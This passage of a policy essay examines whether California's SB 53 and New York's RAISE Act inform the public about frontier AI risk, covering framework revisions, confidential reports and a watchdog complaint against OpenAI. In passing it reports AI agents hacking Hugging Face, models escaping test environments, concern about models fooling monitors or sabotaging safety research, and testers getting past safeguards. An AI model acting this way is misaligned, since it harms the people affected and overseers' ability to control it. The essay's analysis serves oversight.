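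Lawyers have mostly looked at the incentives. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025), a legal publication, called $1 million a high ceiling that would probably encourage companies to comply and keep good records. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought it was too high, complaining that the bill could impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which the penalty clause doesn't provide. Their complaint suggests that they expected the published documents to have legal consequences, although trade groups object to most penalties.

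### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under the framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

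OpenAI had already given its defence in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it could seem to require these safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity that the company uses in-house. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for a model that also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

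Two other passages in the card weaken the defence. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also wrote that it monitored in-house use only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report that these risks call for. So if the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI has come close to conceding the breach, and the dispute depends almost entirely on what one passage in the framework means.

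Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the passage "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. OpenAI's proposed reading has some basis, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out a plan of its own. But OpenAI corrected its promise in the same document that revealed the apparent breach, so accepting its reading requires a good deal of trust.

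The good-faith exception probably wouldn't settle the case, because it applies to a company's statements and not to its duty to comply with its framework. If a court decided that the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't might reduce the fine but wouldn't excuse the breach. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract disputes, judges can interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, and a similar approach here would give companies a strong reason to write clearly.

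When Nolan asked about the allegation, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In the autumn it was still monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit it brought against OpenAI in November concerns a series of hacks by the company's agents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

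The episode is good evidence for part of this view. A small group with no inside access compared two published documents, and within five days of the release OpenAI was publicly defending its compliance with state law. Hardly anyone else had to read either document for this to happen. But the allegation did not establish whether OpenAI had broken the law, and only the attorney general can ask a court to decide that.

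### What developers change without saying so

A public commitment is less useful for holding a company to account if the company can change it without saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often this happens. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who had to act, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

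Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision. A change was "announced" if the account told readers that the commitment had changed and in which direction, and "partially announced" if it named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. If the account didn't identify the change at all, it was "silent". Four of the twelve revisions, all by xAI, came with no account. The other eight contained 392 material changes:

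| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
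| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

Altogether, 30 percent of the changes were silent, or 64 percent under a stricter standard that also counts partially announced changes. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the stricter figure to 49 percent.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced across all twelve revisions, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict standard, developers left 70 percent of the weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to be "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have tested a claim that research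 had doubled in speed, but it is much harder to show that a company has crossed a threshold with no number.

These findings bear on the 30-day rule in both states, which requires developers to justify a material change but not to list what changed. A justification can be sincere and still omit that a threshold no longer has a number. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all edits would provide most of this information. Anthropic published one for its revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it marked all five material changes, while the two accompanying written summaries missed two of them.

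Language models did much of the coding in Zhu's study and all of the independent checks on it. Their labels often differed from Zhu's at the boundary between "announced" and "partially announced", but changing the coder moved the overall rates by only a few percentage points. Zhu doesn't claim that companies meant to hide anything. Some of the documents are voluntary policies that a company doesn't use to comply with SB 53, so the 30-day rule may not cover every revision in the table. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign that it made companies more forthcoming.

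If the attorney general has to enforce whatever text is current, a company that finds a promise inconvenient can replace it and then comply with the weaker version. The public can see what changed only if someone has kept the old text. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53, went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic published an itemised list of the changes but withdrew the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them. For other policies, outsiders keep the records. The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including ones the companies don't announce, and Zhu has released the collected frameworks for others to use.

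### Vague promises and small fines

A company can also avoid breaking its framework by promising very little in it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He was explaining why a violation would be embarrassing, but his description also shows how easily a company could comply.

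This seems to have already happened at Anthropic. Its older policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains detailed commitments. The company wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, calls that framework significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, only the less informative document is legally binding. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the older policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, but urged it to reverse that decision and replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers.

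Numerical limits make breaches easier to see. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI's framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to coding models, but anyone could see that the score exceeded it. Google's framework, by contrast, commits the company to new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated Google product, Deep Think, scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, more than double the 31.1 percent of Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google had already tested. Google first said that its existing evaluations still applied, because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later that it had done additional tests. A week later it released a newer model, which made Gallagher suspect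 that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. Outsiders couldn't check, because only Google had the relevant facts.

A precise promise can also put pressure on a company to understate what its systems can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a legal penalty adds to that pressure, and the company runs most of the tests used to determine whether it has crossed its own threshold.

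Defenders of the laws can reply that leaving the content of the frameworks to developers may be a strength. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Companies can adjust their frameworks as they learn, and many of the changes in Zhu's study may be sensible corrections. This is a reasonable defence of letting companies revise their promises, but it doesn't justify leaving readers to find the revisions themselves.

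A better reply is that the ban on misleading statements applies even if a company's framework is vague. A company that promises almost nothing must still summarise its risk assessments and their results for each new model, and it can't misrepresent them. New York also requires detail, which limits how vague a framework can be. These rules do more to keep the record accurate than to make the promises in it strong.

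Defenders can add that publication lets people compare companies, so a weak framework looks bad beside a rival's. California's expert working group hoped for this kind of "race to the top", but its argument assumed that someone would also verify the disclosures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that verification was needed, comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Lawmakers later dropped the independent audits the committee had proposed.

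The size of the fines is another weakness. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with just over $500 million in yearly revenue, the $1 million maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue. Gallagher doubted that $1 million would deter OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion at the time. Several violations could cost more, and a court finding that a company had broken its safety promises might well hurt it more than the fine. But its reputation would suffer only if customers, investors or voters understood what it had done, and the strictest version of the record view doesn't require them to understand anything.

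OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the act should go further, according to Fortune (2026). The article also quoted an expert who suspected that tougher rules would hold back OpenAI's competitors. Whatever the motive, OpenAI's change of position fits the defenders' argument that a modest law can be a first step.

### Why publish at all?

Legislators required companies to publish their frameworks, even though frameworks filed confidentially with the attorney general could be just as binding. On the record view, the most plausible reason is that legislators expected outsiders to help with enforcement.

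California didn't plan for a large staff to read what companies publish. The California Legislature's analysis estimated that hiring people to enforce the act might cost "in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum", which would pay for perhaps one or two lawyers. Europe's AI Office is better placed to check for changes itself, because it receives every version of a signatory's Framework with a changelog. In California, a watchdog group made the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex. It could do so because it knew what the framework required and understood the system card well enough to see what was missing.

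A few readers can hold a company to its framework even if almost nobody else reads it, but they have to be able to recognise a breach. Besides access to the framework, they need thresholds they can test, earlier versions they can compare and enough detail about the company's evaluations to tell whether it did what it promised.

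## The view that the laws gather evidence for governments and specialists

On another view, lawmakers wrote these laws for the very few people who can tell from a system card whether a company has kept its promises. Officials, professional evaluators and academic researchers need facts about frontier models that only the developers have, and the laws make developers disclose some of those facts. The public benefits later, when governments use what they have learned to write better rules. If this is right, a risk summary hasn't failed just because voters can't follow it.

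### "Trust but verify"

The argument comes from the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) based their advice on the phrase "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to work out how to manage the risks, since they have most of the expertise, but collects enough information to check on them. It gets that information from published safety practices, incident reports and protected whistleblowers.

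The group wanted developers to disclose the tests that they and outsiders run before a release, because the results are early signs of how a model may affect society. It also warned that people might read the results as "safety assurances". Specialists are less likely to make that mistake, because they are used to treating a test result as one piece of evidence among several. The group also wrote that combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users "maximally grows the evidence base". Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, quoted both passages in a letter that appears in the Senate's floor analysis of September 2025. It told legislators that the bill would help gather evidence about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

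Legislators had a practical reason to want evidence. Another California Legislature analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the dilemma they faced. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. A law that mainly collects information avoids this dilemma, because it places a fairly light burden on companies and legislators can use the information when they write the next law.

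*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops this argument. It says SB 53 aims to ease the dilemma "by generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The report calls the act a critical first step, but says California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also says SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

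SB 53 gives this view some support. In its findings, the California Legislature refers to "building a robust and transparent evidence environment" for policymakers. When the Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions each year, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a company or model is covered. It must also consider input from academics, industry and open-source developers, which it collects through a form on its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. These provisions make most sense if legislators expected knowledgeable outsiders to take part.

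Some of the people who worked on the two reports have since joined AI companies or government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California group and, in the Governor of California's signing announcement, welcomed SB 53 as a move towards the group's principles. He then helped write the Carnegie report and now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also helped write the Carnegie report, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' confidential reports. Dean Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves and states that each man worked on it before he moved. Readers should know about the moves when weighing a recommendation to trust the companies, though they don't make the argument wrong. The moves also suggest that companies and regulators are recruiting from the same small group of specialists,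 which will make it hard to find staff for independent checks.

### Reports that only officials see

The strongest support for this view comes from documents the public never receives. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that only the developer's staff use, yet such models may carry some of the greatest risks. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models in-house than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were copies of an unreleased research model.

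Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models, unless it gives the office another "reasonable schedule" in writing. Companies file the summaries through a portal on the page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, published by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of the office. Failing to file carries the same penalty as failing to publish a framework.

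The legislature exempted these summaries from the California Public Records Act and required the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on the public's access to official documents, and the act's justification is that releasing information about in-house use could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The intended readers of the summaries are clearly the office's staff. The record view doesn't explain this part of the law, because outsiders can't hold a company to a document they aren't allowed to read.

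New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to send quarterly summaries to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference guide to the act, notes that these summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, the office must publish or submit a yearly report covering the incidents it has reviewed, anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes it recommends to the act. The legislature has therefore written the evidence view into the statute, since the office that collects the reports also advises on changes to the law.

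Europe's full Model Report is also written for officials. It includes random samples of a model's answers, which a document for the general public would hardly need.

Even the public documents contain material that mainly helps specialists. Both state laws require large developers to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. If a system card shows that an outside laboratory had two weeks to test a model and no access to a version without safeguards, an evaluator can judge how much the laboratory could have missed, but most voters would not know whether two weeks is a long time for such testing.

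The phrase "clearly and conspicuously publish" is harder to reconcile with this view. Specialists will find a safety framework wherever a company puts it, so "conspicuously" seems meant for more casual visitors. Publishing may still be the easiest way to reach researchers, because no official could list in advance everyone who might spot a mistake, but that doesn't explain why the documents have to be easy to notice.

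### What each audience should receive

SB 53 specifies who receives the summaries of risk from in-house use but lets companies decide what to put in them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in the Code, which has companies describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models but does not specify what the description should contain.

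Their proposal covers any model that a developer uses for work that shapes its AI research or the systems behind it, even if customers can also use that model. They want developers to disclose the models' capabilities, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees the arrangement. Their example questions include whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, who may use the model, and what uses are off limits.

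The public would receive high-level or redacted summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would receive the sensitive details through secure channels:

| Information | For the public | For regulators and trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|
| How in-house models relate to released ones | The same information, after a short delay | The information first |
| Share of computing devoted to in-house use | Normalised or high-level figures | Figures that the company can't safely summarise |
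| How staff use the models | Broad kinds of task, such as coding or producing training data | The specific processes involved and how much the models do unsupervised |

Charnock and colleagues give good reasons for some of this. Details of a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or a model trying to get round its safeguards, and news of a large shift towards automated research could push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after every major in-house update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, so that officials could compare one report with the next.

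They also favor summaries for a weaker reason. They acknowledge that a company might attract public scrutiny by revealing that its models work with little human oversight, and they see it as an advantage that summaries reduce the damage to its reputation. Secrecy about how a monitor works protects people, but secrecy about whether models run for days without anyone checking them mostly protects the company. An attacker learns little from that fact, while a citizen might care about it more than anything else in the report. Sorting information by audience makes sense only if the information withheld from the public is dangerous to disclose.

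### Staff and powers

The "verify" half of the argument depends on what the offices do with the documents, and California's act requires very little of them. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, but it has no duty to review their summaries of in-house risk, so it could legally file every summary unread. The act also gives the office no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary or to test the model. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The office's yearly report, which starts in 2027, covers only incidents.

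This is a serious problem for a law meant to inform later policy. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly filings could become a formality unless the office analyses and shares them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that wants stronger regulation, similarly argues that SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

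The state's cost estimates don't suggest a large checking operation either. According to the Senate floor analysis, the Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and legal secretaries, at about $2 million a year. But that estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, under which the department would also have handled incident reports. Lawmakers gave that work to the Office of Emergency Services, and the analysis contains no estimate of its cost there.

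The office also specialises in only some of the relevant risks. Its cybersecurity center shares intelligence about threats, coordinates the response to attacks and assesses risks to critical infrastructure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). That experience is useful for judging a report on a model that can hack, but less so for a report on a model that can troubleshoot virus experiments or one that might sabotage its developer's research. Chen's move to the office suggests that it is recruiting people who know the field, though one appointment doesn't show how much it can check.

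New York's office has stronger powers but, so far, hardly any staff. IRMI notes that it can adopt rules, which could specify what a summary must contain. According to Davis Polk, it also enforces some provisions itself. Narayan suggests that it share confidential AI safety reports securely with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. This would pool the states' few specialists and let more than one set of officials look at each report.

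The AI Office is the best equipped of the three to check a company's claims. It can demand documents and obtain access to a model, so its staff can compare what a company wrote with what the model does. There are doubts, however, about whether its staff and budget are adequate. The evidence view therefore describes the European arrangement fairly well, but in California it describes what the law's supporters hope for better than what the law requires.

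### Private auditors

If the state has too few specialists, it could let private ones do the checking. A mid-2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 2025 analysis, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. A year after signing SB 53, Newsom signed two laws that begin to establish auditors for this work.

SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, recorded opposition from industry associations. The governor's office described the new standards as the first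 in the nation, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

California is creating a profession of auditors but does not yet require the largest frontier developers to submit their safety claims to one. State agencies must first set up the registry and the verification framework, and Newsom has ordered them to fast-track both, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The same announcement recommends requiring companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, which suggests that the new laws do not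 already require this.

It will also be hard to keep auditors independent. An auditor who depends on a few very large companies for work has a reason not to upset them, and AB 1405's standards will have to address this. Still, an auditor with access to a company's records could establish things that neither a voter nor the Office of Emergency Services can learn from a summary.

### Whether the evidence has changed policy

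If SB 53 is meant to inform later laws, its first year should show some sign of that. On 27 October 2026, an Assembly committee held a hearing on the act's outcomes. Members questioned company executives and experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a comprehensive package of bills in the next session.

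Three weeks later the governor's office recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies. Under the proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. California has moved from collecting information to proposing binding rules in just over a year, much as the supporters of "trust but verify" hoped.

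It is harder to tell how much of this came from the documents SB 53 produces. The governor's announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, and the hearing focused on the same kind of event. The best-known incidents were already in the news. The Office of Emergency Services advised on the recommendations, so the confidential summaries may also have influenced them, though nobody outside the government could see how. A sceptic could argue that the incidents alone would have been enough.

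### Can researchers verify a summary?

Researchers outside government have only the public documents, which limits what they can check. For example, a biologist who reads that a developer's model outscored most virologists can put similar questions to the released model, but the company may have tested a version without safeguards, and the public version may refuse to answer. The biologist also can't see the original questions or how the company marked the answers.

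Outsiders do better at finding contradictions between documents, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. They can also notice that a company left out a test it usually runs. Neither method would reveal a false score in an otherwise consistent report.

Charnock and colleagues give examples of closer verification. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its in-house agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States obtained non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways to get past them. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. In each case, the company's grant of access let the testers learn something they could not have learned from a summary.

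The Code commits signatories to giving evaluators this kind of access, but the state laws don't require it. So specialists can use the published documents as leads, but can rarely confirm a company's account from them alone.

### When experts know and the public doesn't

Defenders of this view can accept all these gaps and still argue that experts are the right readers. People cross bridges they couldn't inspect themselves because they have good reason to think a competent engineer inspected them. Similarly, people might reasonably be said to know that a model is safe enough if qualified people have checked it, even if almost nobody else could follow the evidence. Most of what anyone knows about medicines or aircraft also depends on experts' checks.

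The comparison holds only if the experts can speak publicly. A researcher who finds something alarming in a system card can publish it, and a newspaper can explain it to the public. Officials receive summaries of in-house risk under rules designed to keep that information inside the office. They may still act on an alarming summary, and the public may be safer as a result, but people will not know more than before. If the office never mentions the summaries, Californians can't tell whether its staff found them reassuring or didn't read them.

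A virologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, and an evaluator can judge how well the safeguards work. But the people who would bear that danger should decide how much of it is worth accepting in return for what the model offers, and they need some understanding of the danger to do so.

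## The view that the laws promise an informed public and fall short

California's legislature opened SB 53 with sixteen findings that give its reasons for passing the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. Judging by these findings, the legislature wanted the public to learn about frontier AI. Critics can use them to argue that it promised an informed public but required too little of developers to produce one.

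### The findings in California and New York

In finding (f), the legislature declared that public trust in AI would benefit from "access to information regarding, and increased awareness of, frontier AI capabilities". It listed access and awareness separately, which suggests that it didn't expect access to produce awareness automatically. A developer can provide access by posting a document, but this increases awareness only if people learn something from it.

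Finding (k) is stronger because it describes a need for legislation to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems, and alerting people means getting their attention. Finding (l) is a weaker promise because it calls for "timely and accurate information" for the government and the public, which only specialists may be able to follow. But it also describes some developers' reporting as not sufficient for "protection of the public", so legislators apparently thought that information could help keep people safe.

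Defenders of the act can fairly answer that findings impose no duties and that (f) treats awareness mainly as a way to build trust. But the findings are still the best evidence of what legislators said they wanted, and courts can use them to interpret the duties that follow.

The rest of the act would do little to alert the public. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act doesn't require anyone to warn the people in danger. The Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents. The details will be anonymised and aggregated, so even if a newspaper obtains the report, its readers may not learn which company's model was involved.

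Members of the public can take one active role, by reporting critical safety incidents to the office. The office must ask them why the incident qualifies, which few people could answer without studying the statutory definition. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

New York's legislators copied many of California's findings into the chapter amendment, introduced as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Their omissions and small changes affect the argument:

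| California's finding | New York's version |
|---|---|
| (f) Public trust would benefit from access to information about frontier AI capabilities and "increased awareness" of them | Kept word for word |
| (h) Whistleblower protections and "public-facing information sharing" are key ways to increase transparency | Dropped |
| (k) Legislation is needed to "alert policymakers and the public" to serious risks | Dropped |
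| (l) The government and the public need "timely and accurate information" from mandatory reporting | Kept, with "disclosures" replacing "reporting" |
| (p) The legislature intends more transparency, "but" safety will depend partly on developers taking due care | Kept, with "and" replacing "but" |

New York may have dropped (h) only because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The loss of (k) matters more because (k) was the only finding that made getting the public's attention part of the law's job. There is therefore a good case that public understanding is one of California's stated aims, but the case is weaker for New York.

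### "Education" in the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act uses the word "education" only in its name, which seems to promise more. The same is true of the first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The provision in that bill closest to education was a requirement to tell employees about their rights through notices posted in "easily accessible and well-lighted places", which the final act doesn't include.

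Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, didn't describe it as educational either. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) quotes his memo on the four things AI companies needed to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He wrote that the bill "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". He listed the same four requirements on a podcast that May (Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*). "Education" was most likely included in the bill's name to supply the last letter of the acronym.

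The first version did include standards for how useful the documents had to be, but only to specialists. A safety protocol had to be specific enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and to publish a yearly independent audit. Two rounds of changes removed most of this. By June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, amendments had cut two of the four main requirements, leaving the safety plan and the disclosure of incidents. The chapter amendment then replaced the rest of the text with language closer to California's. New York's drafters showed they could write a standard of usefulness for a particular reader, but they did not write one for the general public in either text.

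### A moral argument in four premises

Critics can also argue from what developers owe the people they endanger, whatever the legislatures had in mind:

1. Developers of frontier models impose a risk of catastrophe on people who know much less about it than they do.
2. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others, and knows more about it than they do, has a duty to inform them.
3. Informing people succeeds only if they can use what they are told.
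4. The laws require developers only to publish.

It follows that a developer can obey the laws and still fail in its duty to inform. Each premise is open to challenge.

### Who imposes the risk?

A developer could reply that it doesn't impose the risk. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the terrorist is to blame. And developers may not know much more than anyone else, since nobody can say how likely such an attack is.

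The first version of the RAISE Act answered the point about blame sensibly by holding a developer responsible for harm done by someone else only if the developer had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". A person who keeps explosives in an unlocked shed endangers the neighbours, even if no harm will occur unless a thief takes them. Both final acts similarly count a risk as catastrophic only if the developer's activities would materially contribute to the harm.

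Developers are uncertain how likely a catastrophe is, but they know how their models performed in tests and what users have tried to do with them. On the podcast, Bores compared the danger of leaving this knowledge with companies to the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew that their products caused cancer or climate change and publicly denied it. The comparison is imperfect, because several AI developers have publicly warned about their own technology. But people can't learn from a general warning what a company found when it tested a particular model.

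### Why would a risk create a duty to inform?

People often impose risks on others without explaining them. Drivers owe pedestrians care, and airlines owe it to people who live under flight paths, but neither explains the risks to them. Information seems to matter only when someone has a choice to make. A surgeon has to explain an operation because the patient can refuse it. Californians can't refuse to live with frontier models, so explaining the risk to them might seem pointless.

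But driving is a familiar risk, and most people who bear it also impose it on others. The risk from frontier models is unfamiliar, and a handful of companies impose it on everyone else. People who can't individually refuse such a risk can still vote, protest, prepare for an emergency or press for stricter rules, and they need information to do any of these well. The EU's 2012 Seveso III Directive already includes something like this duty to inform for factories that handle dangerous chemicals. People whom a major accident could affect can't veto the factory, but they must regularly receive clear and intelligible information about safety measures and what to do in an accident, without having to ask for it.

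This reply supports a narrower duty than critics might want. People need information relevant to what they can do, such as what kind of harm a model makes more likely and how the company decided the risk was acceptable, but they don't need every test score.

### A fair opportunity to learn

The most serious objection is that a developer has done its duty to inform people once it has given them a fair opportunity to learn about the risk, since some of them will never be interested and the developer can't be at fault for that.

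The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon discussed a comparable case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). City officials have to move hazardous waste. They fence off the site and warn residents to stay away, but one resident who has heard the warnings goes in out of curiosity and is harmed. Scanlon argued that if the officials did enough to protect people and give them a chance to avoid the danger, the resident has no valid complaint against them. In his view, the officials didn't have to make sure everyone took the warning seriously.

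This is convincing, and it rules out any version of the argument that makes developers responsible for what the public actually understands. But the officials' defence depends on the quality of the warning. Suppose they had published only a chemical analysis of the waste, on page 212 of a planning document. Residents who walked into the site could reasonably say they never had a fair opportunity to avoid it. As O'Neill's distinction between disclosure and communication suggests, an opportunity to learn must be one the intended audience can take.

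A weaker version of the premise still holds. A developer has informed people if it has told them about the risk in a way they could find and understand with reasonable effort, whether or not they make that effort. That standard is still higher than the one in the state laws. The hypothetical 300-page system card discussed earlier complied in both states even though most readers would not understand the risk summary on page 212.

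### Informed through institutions

Defenders of the laws can also argue that published information reaches the public through intermediaries. Few voters read a state budget, but they hear from journalists, opposition politicians and campaign groups whether the state is running out of money. A democratic public learns about most complicated subjects this way, and there is no obvious reason why AI should be different. Many people seem content with this. Bores said that when he mentions his technical background to constituents, they usually thank him, because they are "terrified" and glad that someone is thinking about it.

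A developer therefore doesn't have to write for every voter, as long as people voters trust can check and explain its claims. Whether the laws meet this lower standard depends on what those people receive. Journalists and campaigners see the same published summaries as everyone else. Officials receive more, but in confidence. Budgets are different because auditors inspect the accounts and can publish what they find.

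There may also be too few people to do the explaining. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026), a newcomer's introduction to the field, cites an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety in politics related to California's legislature. The estimate is informal and leaves out journalists and academics, but the companies these staff would have to follow release new models every few months.

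News coverage also tends to convey disputes better than risks. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, newspaper readers could learn that the company might have broken a promise, but they were less likely to learn how dangerous the model was, because the dispute wasn't about that. A model that raises serious risks without provoking a dispute may get no coverage.

The argument shows that developers can comply with the laws without doing everything they owe the public. That isn't necessarily a fault in the laws, since no legislature enforces every moral duty. It does count against SB 53, because California's legislators said in a finding that they wanted the public alerted. It counts less against New York's law, which dropped that finding, and less still against the EU's Code, under which the public gets summaries only where they help to assess or reduce a risk.

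### Three disclosure fallacies

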